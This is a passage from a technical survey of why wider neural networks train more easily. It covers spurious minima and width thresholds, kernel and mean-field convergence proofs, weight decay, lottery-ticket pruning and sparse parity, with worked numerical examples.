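$$\frac{P_{n+1}}{P_n}\;\ge\;0.156\,\|w^{\text{out}}\|_1\,(n+1)^2\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\right)^{n}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{C}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\|w^{\text{out}}\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the target's output weights. The fourth root comes from the flat direction that splitting opens. At an exact solution the error is zero, so $M$ is zero too, and for a smooth activation the loss rises only as $t^4$ when two copies move apart. The constant $C$ bounds how fast it rises. If the output weights add up to 8, $C=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the bound guarantees that each added neuron improves the odds from five neurons onwards. But the guaranteed factor keeps growing with $n$, and a probability cannot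 exceed 1. With $\epsilon$ and $C$ fixed, the bound can therefore hold only over a limited range of widths.

### When the last layer can fit every example

A network with enough neurons has no bad basins, even without assuming a planted target. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2020) proves this for fully connected networks of any depth whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, $N$. The activation can be any continuous function, and the loss can be any convex function of the output. The inputs only have to differ from each other in at least one coordinate.

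The proof concentrates on the output layer. The last hidden layer turns each example into a list of numbers, called its features, and the network's answer is a weighted sum of them. Suppose two examples have the features $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$, and the correct answer to both is 5. Output weights of 1 and 2 give 5 for both. If the second example had the features $(2,4)$ instead, its answer would always be twice the first example's, so no output weights could give 5 for both.

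In general, the output layer can fit any answers if the $N$ lists of features are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least $N$ neurons. If the output weights then move in a straight line to values that fit every example, while all the other weights stay fixed, the errors all shrink by the same proportion and the loss falls steadily to zero.

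If the features are not independent, almost any tiny change to the hidden weights makes them independent. Li and colleagues first prove this for smooth activations whose value and derivatives at zero, up to a sufficiently high order, are all non-zero. They then approximate other activations, including ReLU, with such functions and show that no bad basin can appear in the limit.

Li and colleagues' result for ReLU is slightly limited because it does not exclude valleys that extend to infinity. They define a basin as a closed and bounded set of parameter settings with higher loss everywhere immediately around it, and such a valley is not bounded.

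No threshold below $N$ neurons works for all data. For any $N$ different one-dimensional inputs, Li and colleagues construct answers for which a network with $N-1$ neurons has a strict spurious minimum. This is a worst case, and typical problems may need fewer neurons. In the planted experiments, the loss averages over infinitely many inputs, so no finite network meets the threshold, yet two spare neurons were nearly always enough.

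### Why spurious minima can survive at any width

Ding and colleagues prove that spurious local minima can exist no matter how wide the network is. This seems to contradict the theorem on basins, which the same three researchers proved in another paper.

A small ReLU example shows how such a minimum arises. Let the examples be $x=-1,0,1$ with answers $1,0,1$, and give every neuron a bias so large that it is on for all three. Each neuron then computes a straight line over these examples, and so does the whole network. The best straight line here is the constant $2/3$, with a loss of $1/9$. Small parameter changes leave every neuron on, so the network still computes a straight line and cannot do better. This is a spurious local minimum, and it exists however many neurons the network has.

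It is not a bad basin, though. With several neurons, the first neuron's bias can be gradually lowered while the others compensate, so the output on all three examples stays the same. Once the first neuron switches off at $x=-1$, the network's function can bend upwards there, towards the correct answer of 1, and the loss falls.

The same reasoning reconciles the two theorems in general. Independent features always allow the loss to decrease, so the features at a spurious minimum must be dependent. With at least $N$ neurons, dependent features mean that some combination of output weights can change without affecting any answer. Every spurious minimum in such a network therefore lies on a line of equal loss and is never strict. Gradient descent can still stop on such a plateau.

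Ding and colleagues prove two versions of their result, for different activations:

- If the activation has a straight segment, as ReLU does, spurious minima exist for almost all data that the network can fit, as long as every hidden layer is wider than the input and there are more than $d+1$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs.
- If the activation is smooth and curved somewhere, as the sigmoid is, spurious minima exist for almost all inputs but only for specially chosen answers. The number of examples must exceed $d^2/2+3d/2$, or 65 for ten inputs.

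For a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, one input and more than five training examples, the paper shows that spurious minima exist for a set of target answers that isn't vanishingly small. This disproved a classical theorem that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and at least $N$ neurons have no spurious minima. The paper concludes that the absence of spurious minima may not explain why extra width helps. It doesn't show that wide networks are hard to train, or how often training would end in one of these minima.

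### Wide networks with fewer neurons than examples

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) shows that far fewer than one neuron per example can be enough to keep most, though not necessarily all, of the parameter space free of spurious minima.

The parameter space of a ReLU network divides into regions according to which neurons are on for which examples. Within a region, each output changes smoothly with the weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of each example's output with respect to each weight. At a local minimum inside a region the gradient is zero, so $J^\top e=0$, where $e$ lists the $N$ errors. If the $N$ rows of $J$ are linearly independent, the only solution is $e=0$, so a region where this holds has no spurious minimum in its interior.

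The rows can be independent once there are as many input weights as examples, so a network with $d$ inputs needs about $N/d$ neurons for $N$ examples. With 10,000 examples and 100 inputs, that is about 100 neurons instead of 10,000. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that all but a small fraction of the on/off patterns have no spurious minima if the network has this width and also meets a second lower bound on width, which grows only logarithmically.

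However, the theorem counts every conceivable pattern, including those that no choice of weights can produce. With 2 inputs and 20 examples in general position, one neuron without a bias can produce only 40 of the 1,048,576 patterns. The patterns that occur could all belong to the small bad fraction. The problem disappears if there are at least as many inputs as examples, since every pattern can then occur.

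Two further results address the gap. For one-dimensional inputs, the paper counts only the patterns that occur, but needs $2N\ln(N/\varepsilon)$ neurons to keep the bad fraction below $\varepsilon$. For 100 examples and a bad fraction of 1%, this is about 1,840 neurons, far more than one per example. For more inputs, the paper proves that if the examples are sufficiently distinct, random Gaussian weights give independent rows with high probability at a width proportional to $N/d$, plus a logarithmic term. In its experiments, the width at which random networks had independent rows likewise grew in proportion to the number of examples and shrank as the number of inputs rose. These results cover the region where training starts, but training can move through many others.

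Below this width, spurious minima can still get better as neurons are added. Within a region, Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2018), in *Effect of Depth and Width on Local Minima in Deep Learning*, treat a local minimum as a least-squares fit that uses all the ways in which the weights can change the outputs. An extra neuron adds up to $d$ more. If the inputs and answers are pure Gaussian noise and the on/off patterns are fixed and varied enough, a local minimum of a network with $m$ neurons has a loss of roughly

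$$L\approx\left(1-\frac{md}{N}\right)\frac{\|y\|^2}{2}$$

when $md$ is far below $N$, where $y$ lists the correct answers. When $md$ is far above $N$, the loss is zero. With 10 inputs and 10,000 examples, each added neuron removes about 0.1% of the original loss. This measures how well a network can memorise noise, so it doesn't predict how many neurons a structured task needs. It does show that the benefit of width can begin well before there are enough parameters to fit the data exactly.

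### Solutions at infinity

A narrow network can also fail without being stuck, because the loss approaches its lowest possible value only as the weights grow without bound. The cubic example from the start of this section does this. Two neurons can escape from $1.4x^3$ by moving their biases to $t$ and $-t$, but there is no best setting for them to reach. If one chooses the best output weights for each $t$, the loss is about 0.0009 at $t=1$, 0.00007 at $t=2$ and 0.000015 at $t=3$. It keeps falling but never becomes zero. With a third neuron an exact solution exists, and all its weights are small:

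$$\tfrac16(x+1)^3+\tfrac16(x-1)^3-\tfrac13x^3=x .$$

Ibragimov and colleagues prove the general rule for neurons that raise their input to the power $p$ and a target that is a sloping line. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero at any width, but it reaches zero only if the network has at least $p$ neurons. In a narrower network, the parameters must grow without bound as the loss approaches zero.

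Earlier proofs cited by Ibragimov and colleagues show that one-layer networks with the sigmoid and several other smooth activations can also lack a best finite setting, even for smooth targets. But one-layer ReLU networks of any width have one if there is a limit to how fast the target changes.

*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) identifies a similar structure in more general networks. Along a channel, the input weights of two neurons become equal, while their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity and the loss falls extremely slowly. Two large, opposite outputs nearly cancel, and the small difference between the neurons is what remains. If their input weights are $w\pm\varepsilon u$ and their output weights are $\pm c/2\varepsilon$, then as $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

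$$\frac{c}{2\varepsilon}\left[\sigma\big((w+\varepsilon u)^\top x\big)-\sigma\big((w-\varepsilon u)^\top x\big)\right]\;\to\;c\,(u^\top x)\,\sigma'(w^\top x).$$

The result is a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate, $\sigma'(w^\top x)$, which for ReLU is either on or off. Two ordinary neurons can only approximate this gated linear unit.

These channels run parallel to the lines of critical points that neuron splitting creates. As $\beta$ grows along such a line, the copies' output weights $\beta a$ and $(1-\beta)a$ also grow without bound in opposite directions. The loss stays constant along the line but keeps falling along the channel.

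A channel is easy to mistake for a local minimum because the loss barely changes from one step to the next. The weights can be used to tell them apart, because in a channel two neurons have nearly identical input weights, and their output weights keep growing with opposite signs.

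## Proofs that gradient descent succeeds in very wide networks

### Why a good loss surface is not enough

If a loss surface has no bad basins, every starting point has a path to the lowest loss along which the loss never increases. Gradient descent may still fail to follow such a path, because it can stop on a plateau, as in the earlier ReLU examples, or take far too long.

A network with one input and 20 layers, each a single neuron without an activation function, multiplies its input by the product of its 20 weights. If the product should be 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2\cdots w_{20}-1)^2$, and every local minimum is a global one. But if every weight starts at 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is about $0.5^{19}$, or two millionths. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent then needs about 150,000 steps to get near a solution. With 40 layers, it needs about 70 billion.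 *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) cites a proof that training time can also grow exponentially with depth in such networks when the weights start at standard random values.

ReLU networks add a further difficulty because their loss has kinks, where a step against the gradient could raise the loss. Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory* outlines a two-step proof for deep networks that handles this. The first step shows that if the network is large enough, the gradient is large wherever the loss is large, so no local minimum blocks training. The second shows that the extra size also makes the loss smooth enough for steps against the gradient to lower it. The required number of parameters is polynomial in the number of examples, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of that number.

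### The kernel argument

One line of proof starts from the fact that a network is nearly linear in its weights if they change very little. Near the starting weights $W_0$,

$$f(x;W)\approx f(x;W_0)+\langle\nabla f(x;W_0),\,W-W_0\rangle .$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;W_0)$ then acts as a fixed list of features for each input, and training only has to find the right weighted sum of them. This is a linear fitting problem, so it has no local minima worse than the best fit. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced this way of analysing wide networks. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) explains that the features of an infinitely wide network stay fixed, as far as they matter for training, over any finite training time.

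Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a guarantee for networks of finite width. They studied

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\max\{0,w_r^\top x\},$$

where each output weight $a_r$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the input weights $w_r$ start at standard normal values and change during training. All inputs have length 1.

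Instead of following the weights, Du and colleagues followed the predictions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ on the $n$ examples. Correcting the error on example $j$ also changes the prediction for example $i$, by an amount proportional to the inner product of their gradients. These inner products form the kernel matrix $H$:

$$H_{ij}=x_i^\top x_j\times(\text{share of neurons that are on for both } x_i \text{ and } x_j).$$

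With infinitely small steps and correct answers $y$, the predictions change according to

$$\frac{du}{dt}=H\,(y-u).$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ determine how fast different patterns of error shrink, and the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, sets the slowest rate.

Two training inputs that point in nearly the same direction make $\lambda$ small. If the angle between two inputs is $\theta$, a random neuron is active for both with probability $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$. In a very wide network, this gives $H_{12}=\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, and the diagonal entries are $1/2$. For perpendicular inputs, both eigenvalues of $H$ are 0.5. For inputs 10 degrees apart, they are about 0.965 and 0.035. In that case, the network learns the difference between the two answers about 28 times more slowly than their average, because nearly the same neurons respond to both inputs. Du and colleagues proved that $\lambda$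 is positive in the infinite-width limit whenever no two inputs are parallel.

If the network is wide enough, they showed, the errors shrink exponentially:

$$\|u(t)-y\|^2\le e^{-\lambda t}\,\|u(0)-y\|^2 .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue in the infinite-width limit. The squared error is guaranteed to fall by a factor of 1,000 by time 14 for the perpendicular inputs, and by about time 200 for inputs 10 degrees apart.

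### Why the first proofs needed so many neurons

This guarantee requires $H$ to stay close to its starting value, which means that few neurons can switch on or off for any example during training. Width helps because, with $m$ neurons, each only has to move by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ for their combined effect to change the output as much as the task requires.

The required width follows from two estimates. The slope of the loss for one neuron is at most $\sqrt{n/m}\,\|u-y\|$. Adding this up while the error shrinks exponentially gives a total movement of at most

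$$\frac{2}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac nm}\;\|u(0)-y\|\;\approx\;\frac{2n}{\lambda\sqrt m},$$

since the initial error over $n$ examples typically has a length of about $\sqrt n$. Du and colleagues also proved that the kernel keeps at least half of its smallest eigenvalue if no neuron moves further than about $\lambda/n^2$. The movement stays within this limit if, leaving out constants,

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{n^6}{\lambda^4}.$$

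The argument is not circular, even though the shrinking of the errors and the small movement of the weights depend on each other. If any neuron reached the limit, there would be a first moment when this happened. The errors would have been shrinking until then, so the neuron could not have moved that far. Therefore, no neuron ever reaches the limit.

For 1,000 examples, $n^6$ is $10^{18}$. The eigenvalues of the limiting matrix average $1/2$, its diagonal entry, so $\lambda$ is at most $1/2$ and dividing by $\lambda^4$ multiplies the result by at least 16. The theorem therefore requires at least $1.6\times10^{19}$ neurons, ignoring constants and a factor of $1/\delta^3$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With 100 inputs, that is at least $1.6\times10^{18}$ weights per training example. By comparison, Wide ResNet, an image-recognition network that Du and colleagues mention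 as an example of heavy overparameterisation, has about 100 parameters per example.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that $\lambda$ tends to zero as the training set grows, so the required width rises faster than $n^6$. Du and colleagues used the simplest probability estimates to keep the proof clean and expected others to improve the bound.

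### How the requirement fell

A much simpler method fits the data with far fewer neurons. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) freezes the random input weights and trains only the output weights. For typical data, this reaches zero training error with $n$ neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, much like the $n$-neuron theorem on bad basins. Training the hidden layer as well probably doesn't require $10^{16}$ times as many neurons. The difference reflects how hard it is to analyze a hidden layer whose weights change during training.

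When the hidden layer is trained, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduced the requirement by counting parameters instead of neurons. With $d$ inputs and a smooth activation, gradient descent provably fits any answers once the number of weights, $md$, exceeds a constant times $n^2$. For ReLU the condition is $md\ge Cn^4/d^2$, or about $n^4/d^3$ neurons. Both results assume inputs spread randomly over a sphere, with $n$ between $d$ and a multiple of $d^2$. If we know only that the inputs are some distance apart, the ReLU bound grows at least as fast as $n^9$, so much of the improvement comes from assuming well-spread data.

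Even these bounds are far above the widths that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi found were needed in experiments. They trained small networks on 100 or 200 examples with random inputs and random answers, ten times for each combination of width and input dimension. Training began to succeed once the number of weights slightly exceeded the number of examples. With 100 examples and an input dimension of 20, that is just over 5 neurons, whereas the formulas give 500 for a smooth activation and 12,500 for ReLU, leaving out constants. A network with fewer weights than examples generally cannot fit random answers, so training needed barely more weights than the minimum needed to represent a solution.

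In classification, the network only has to get the sign of each answer right, which allows a different kind of bound. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, assumed that the fixed features of an infinitely wide network separate the two classes with margin $\gamma$, so that every example lies at least $\gamma$ on the correct side. To bring the average training loss down to $\epsilon$ with probability $1-3\delta$, a width of

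$$m\ge\frac{65{,}536}{\gamma^8}\left(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}+\ln(4/\epsilon)\right)^2$$

is enough. The number of examples now appears only inside a logarithm. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$, going from a thousand examples to a million raises the required width by just 23%, if the margin stays the same.

The margin $\gamma$ matters far more. Halving it multiplies the required width by 256, and even at the largest possible margin, $1/2$, the formula gives about two billion neurons for 1,000 examples. If the labels are random, the margin is usually at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$, so $1/\gamma^8$ grows at least as fast as $n^4$ and the width again depends strongly on the number of examples. The improvement therefore applies to tasks in which inputs and labels are clearly related. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues extends the result to ReLU networks with $L$ layers, at a width proportional to $L^{16}/\gamma^8$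 up to logarithmic factors, where $L^{16}$ alone is $10^{16}$ for ten layers.

The table compares the requirements for a network with one hidden layer, 1,000 examples and 100 inputs. Only the figure for Ji and Telgarsky includes the constants.

| Source | Width | Neurons | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | $n^6/\lambda^4$ | at least $1.6\times10^{19}$ | ReLU, no parallel inputs |
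| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, theorem | $n^4/d^3$ | $10^6$ | ReLU, random inputs |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, theorem | $n^2/d$ | $10^4$ | smooth activation, random inputs |
| Ji and Telgarsky | logarithmic in $n$, times $1/\gamma^8$ | at least $2\times10^9$ | ReLU, two classes with margin $\gamma$ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, experiments | just over $n/d$ | just over 10, if the pattern for 100 and 200 examples continues | random inputs and answers |

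### What the kernel regime leaves out

A network can behave like its linear approximation without being very wide. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model does so if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large constant. If the constant is 1,000, the weights need to move only a thousandth as far to produce the same change in output, so the linear approximation stays accurate. The paper calls this lazy training. The model still needs enough parameters to fit the data, but a large constant can replace the enormous width that the theorems above require.

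Lazy training is also a poor description of what makes neural networks useful, because the features stay as they were at the random start and the network never learns which aspects of the input matter. Ji and Telgarsky discuss a task where this is a disadvantage. Each input has $d$ coordinates, and exactly one of the first two is non-zero. The label is $+1$ if it is the first and $-1$ if it is the second, and the other coordinates are random distractions. Four ReLU neurons can solve this by computing $|x_1|-|x_2|$. But according to a lower bound that Ji and Telgarsky cite, any classifier that relies on the fixed kernel features needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, which is around a million for a thousand coordinates.

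For the same task, Ji and Telgarsky prove that with at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ neurons, the initial features fail half the time to separate even four suitably chosen examples. For $d=1{,}602$, this applies to networks of up to ten neurons. When the features fail, the kernel argument cannot be used, even though a network with four neurons can express the solution. They point out that gradient descent might still succeed at such widths, but proving it would require going beyond the kernel argument.

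### Treating the neurons as a distribution

The second line of proof lets the neurons move a long way. Suppose the network averages its neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\max\{0,w_i^\top x\},$$

and training changes both $a_i$ and $w_i$. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so the function depends only on how the pairs $(a_i,w_i)$ are distributed. In the mean-field limit, $m$ goes to infinity and the list of neurons becomes a continuous distribution $\mu$. Petit and colleagues stress that the choice between this regime and the kernel regime comes from the scaling. Dividing by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ forces each neuron to move substantially, so the network learns features.

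Mixing two distributions of neurons half and half averages their outputs. A loss that is convex in the output, such as the squared error, is therefore also convex in the distribution $\mu$, so it has no spurious minima over $\mu$. But gradient descent cannot remove neurons in one place and create them in another. It can only move each neuron continuously, so the whole distribution can get stuck. This happens in the $|x|$ example when all the weights start positive and no neuron responds to negative inputs.

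Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, showed how a suitable start rules this out. Let $G(a,w)$ be the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a small share of neurons with parameters $(a,w)$. With $e(x)$ for the error and a squared loss,

$$G(a,w)=a\,\mathbb{E}\left[e(x)\max\{0,w^\top x\}\right].$$

If $G$ is negative somewhere, adding neurons there would lower the loss, so the distribution isn't optimal. Conversely, a distribution is optimal if $G$ is zero at every neuron present and never negative elsewhere. So if training ends at a distribution that isn't optimal, $G$ must be negative in some direction where there are no neurons.

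Now suppose a few neurons do lie near that direction. Each neuron moves down the slope of $G$. Doubling both $a$ and $w$ multiplies $G$ by four, and for a function with this property the squared length of the neuron changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2+\|w\|^2\right)=-4\,G(a,w).$$

Where $G$ is negative, the neuron grows exponentially, because the magnitude of $G$ increases with the neuron's size. The distribution moves away from the bad endpoint, so training cannot have converged there. In the $|x|$ example, even a tiny share of neurons with negative weights would grow until the network fitted the negative inputs.

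The proof requires the initial neurons to cover every direction, and Chizat and Bach show that training preserves a suitable form of this coverage. It also requires homogeneity, meaning that scaling a neuron scales its output. Under these conditions, if training converges, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem doesn't establish how fast training converges or how wide the network must be. Du and colleagues add that the result is only formal, not fully rigorous, for ReLU, because its kink breaks the smoothness assumptions.

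No finite network can have a neuron in every direction. With 100 inputs, even one neuron for each combination of positive and negative input weights would take $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, neurons. Far fewer seem to be enough in practice. In Chizat and Bach's experiments, networks with a modest number of neurons behaved as predicted for the infinite-width limit, even with many inputs. They also did far better than networks with a very large number of neurons in which only the output weights were trained, which suggests that training the input weights can replace a great deal of width.

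*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) gives a more exact condition on coverage for networks without an activation function. If the starting weights are spread widely enough, as measured by a quantity called the support gap, gradient descent with small steps converges exponentially to the global minimum. In a small network, the sample of starting weights can be too small to have a positive support gap, even when the distribution it was drawn from has one. The guarantee then does not apply.

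### Extending the argument to GELU and attention

Many current networks use smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU instead of ReLU. These resemble ReLU for large inputs but curve near zero, so doubling a neuron's input weights doesn't exactly double its output. Chizat and Bach's argument for ReLU relies on this kind of exact scaling, so it doesn't directly apply to GELU or SiLU. They also covered bounded activations such as the sigmoid, for networks with a single output.

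Petit and colleagues, in May 2026, replaced exact scaling with what they call escape regions. These rely only on the output being linear in the output weights $a$, which gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{\|a\|^2}{2}=-G .$$

An escape region is a set of parameters in which $G$ stays below some fixed negative number along a neuron's whole path, even if the distribution of the other neurons shifts slightly. The output weights of any neuron in such a region grow without limit, which rules out convergence. If every bad endpoint has an escape region and the starting distribution covers the whole parameter space, training can converge only to a global minimum. Petit and colleagues construct these regions for several classes of activation, including GELU and SiLU, under additional technical conditions. Their result allows the standard Gaussian starting distribution.

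They also apply the method to an attention layer, the part of a language model that lets each word draw on information from others. Such a layer has several heads working in parallel, and the number of heads plays the role of width. The proof covers a single layer with infinitely many heads. It treats the product of each head's query and key matrices as one trainable matrix, whereas in practice training adjusts the two separately. The theorem makes the mean-field explanation relevant to more architectures, but as before, it assumes convergence and gives no sufficient number of heads.

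### Proofs with little or no extra width

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent fails in narrower networks, and several other results prove that it succeeds in them on particular tasks.

In the clearest case, the network has no spare neurons. A linear function $a^\top x$ requires two ReLU neurons, since $a^\top x=\max\{0,a^\top x\}-\max\{0,-a^\top x\}$. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent learns such a function with exactly two neurons, from small random starting weights and with both layers trained. The number of examples only has to exceed a constant multiple of the number of inputs, and the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows. The network adds one neuron's output and subtracts the other's, which matches the formula for the target. In the $|x|$ example, the network adds both outputs, and training with two neurons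 fails half the time. Success at minimal width thus depends heavily on the task, and neither example shows how many neurons a typical task needs.

For neurons that square their input, the necessary width is much better understood. Such a network computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^m (w_i^\top x)^2=x^\top Zx,\qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^m w_iw_i^\top .$$

With at least as many neurons as inputs ($m\ge d$), $Z$ can be any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, and the squared error is convex in $Z$. Earlier work therefore treated these widths as safe. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) finds that training also reaches the global minimum at somewhat smaller widths, down to a threshold below which it ends at a higher loss.

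Their analysis lets the number of examples $n$ grow in proportion to $d^2$. A width of $d$ is then proportional to $\sqrt n$, so a million examples might require around a thousand neurons. This is far below $n^6$, and the network has about as many weights as there are examples. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, including an assumption about how training settles in the long run, but simulations support the predictions. The result does not carry over directly to ReLU, because a squared neuron, unlike a ReLU neuron, cannot point in the wrong direction.

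### When weight decay makes extreme width necessary

Researchers have proved that enormous width is necessary in one setting, where training includes weight decay, a penalty $\lambda_{\text{wd}}\|\theta\|^2$ that keeps the parameters small. Practitioners often use weight decay, but the theorems on kernels above assume there is none. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and this penalty. It proves that nearly all regions with a fixed on/off pattern contain a global minimum and no spurious minima if the width exceeds roughly the smaller of $n^d$ and $2^n$. Karhadkar and colleagues had earlier shown that, without weight decay, about $n/d$ neurons are enough to make regions with spurious minima rare.

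Boursier and colleagues prove that this extreme width is also necessary when the inputs are perpendicular. Each neuron then stays on for the same examples throughout training. With $n$ examples, there are $2^n$ possible patterns of which examples a neuron is on for, and the global minimum requires neurons with two particular patterns, both of which must occur by chance at the start. If the penalty is small enough, a network of a million neurons trained on 100 examples, at least half of which have labels of the same sign, has less than a one in a billion chance of reaching the global minimum.

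However, a network can miss this minimum and still succeed at the task. Many parameter settings fit the data, and weight decay singles out the one with the smallest weights. The exponential width lets training reach that setting, but fitting the data can take far fewer neurons. Boursier and colleagues cite a proof that, on the same kind of data and without weight decay, a number of neurons proportional to $\log n$ is enough to fit every example.

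Large width is also not sufficient by itself, because the size of the starting weights matters. For one family of datasets, Boursier and colleagues prove that training from sufficiently small starting weights produces a network equivalent to a single neuron, however wide it is. That network fits the data almost exactly but is not the global minimum of the penalised loss. In an experiment with 100 neurons and five inputs, small starting weights concentrated along a few directions within 1,000 passes through the data. With large starting weights, the network fitted the data while its neurons still pointed in many directions, which began to concentrate only after around ten million passes.

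Small starting weights can cause a more serious problem without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues cite a proof that even infinitely wide ReLU networks can then converge to spurious local minima and fail to fit their data. The neurons turn towards a few directions while they are still tiny, so they can lose the coverage of directions that the mean-field argument relies on before any of them has grown. For networks with weight decay and realistic widths, researchers don't yet know how much larger the final weights are than the smallest possible ones. Boursier and colleagues suspect that the difference is often slight.

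## Whether the extra size is needed only during training

A trained network can often lose most of its weights with little loss of accuracy. Pruning removes weights or neurons, and the simplest method deletes the weights closest to zero. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, note that pruning can cut parameters by more than 90% without reducing accuracy. Training only the remaining connections would take less computation, but when researchers gave pruned networks new random weights and trained them from scratch, the networks usually ended up less accurate. This suggests that the deleted weights help during training, even though the finished network doesn't need them.

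### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin suspected that the surviving connections could train on their own if they kept their original starting values. They tested this as follows:

1. Give a large network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the fifth of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
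5. Train the smaller network, then repeat from step 3.

The smaller network is a winning ticket if it matches the original's accuracy without needing more training steps. About 21% of the weights remain after seven rounds of pruning, and about 3.5% after fifteen.

One of the networks they tested, Lenet, has 266,000 weights and classifies handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, it reached its best loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6%, or fewer than 10,000 weights, it still performed as well as the full network.

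To test whether the starting values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the surviving connections but gave them new random ones. With 21% of the weights remaining, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times faster than these networks and was half a percentage point more accurate. The pattern of connections alone therefore doesn't explain its success.

In the Lenet experiment, all the networks that kept at least 5% of their weights eventually fitted their training data perfectly, including those given new random values, so the experiment doesn't show that small networks get stuck in local minima. The networks differed in how fast they learned and how well they generalised.

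The procedure also requires training the large network first to find out which connections to keep, then repeating the training for every round of pruning. It shows that a small trainable network exists inside the large one, but finding it takes more computation than ordinary training.

### Larger networks need a short period of full-size training

The original procedure often fails on larger networks. Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, at its usual learning rate (step size). They found some only after they raised the rate gradually at the start of training.

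In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found a more general remedy. They trained the full network for a short time and saved its weights. After pruning, they reset the remaining weights to these saved values instead of their random starting values. For ResNet-20, a network with 274,000 weights, resetting to the random start left the pruned network 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full one. Resetting to the weights from step 500, less than 1% of the way through training, closed the gap. For ResNet-50, a much larger network, the weights had to come from about 5.5% of the way through training.

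To investigate why a short period of training helps, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same weights but showed them the examples in different random orders. They then measured the error along a straight line from one copy's final weights to the other's. If the error stays flat, both copies have ended in the same low region of the loss surface. Most full-size networks failed this test when they were copied before any training, with the error between the two copies rising to the level of random guessing. They passed when they were copied after a short period of training or at any later point. Heavily pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they also passed the test.

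This fits the idea that early full-size training determines which region the network will end in, after which a much smaller network can finish training. The evidence is a correlation, but a second result also supports the idea. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, resetting to a later step also allowed the pruned networks to reach zero training error, which, unlike the Lenet result, is an improvement in training itself.

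The same experiments roughly indicate how much the extra size contributes. Frankle and colleagues compared how small they could make pruned networks and networks with randomly deleted connections while staying within 0.2 percentage points of the full network's accuracy.

| Network | Weights needed with random deletion | Weights needed with pruning and resetting |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 80% | 13.4% |
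| VGG-16 | 16.8% | 1.2% |

Random deletion required about six times as many weights for ResNet-20 and fourteen times as many for VGG-16. These ratios don't prove that training needs that much extra size, because random deletion is a crude way to shrink a network. A well-designed small network might train at sizes where a randomly thinned one does not.

### Width as many attempts at once

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more small networks that might have a lucky start. They stressed that they had not tested this. As in the $|x|$ example, each extra neuron is another chance of a good start. If each neuron has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one starts well is about 10% with ten neurons and over 99% with 500.

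*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect on a task called sparse parity. The task is like working out the wiring of a light bulb with $n$ switches, of which only $k$ are connected. Flipping any connected switch turns the bulb on if it was off, and off if it was on. The learner sees random switch settings along with the state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches are connected. Looking at only some of the connected switches doesn't help, because whatever their settings, the bulb is equally likely to be on or off.

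The task needs little data but a lot of computation. If three of 50 switches are connected to the bulb, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A wrong set predicts the bulb correctly half the time, so 25 examples are almost always enough to rule out every wrong set. But the learner still has to check the sets, and if ten of 100 switches are connected, there are about 17 trillion. Researchers believe that no method that tolerates errors in the data can be much faster than trying them all.

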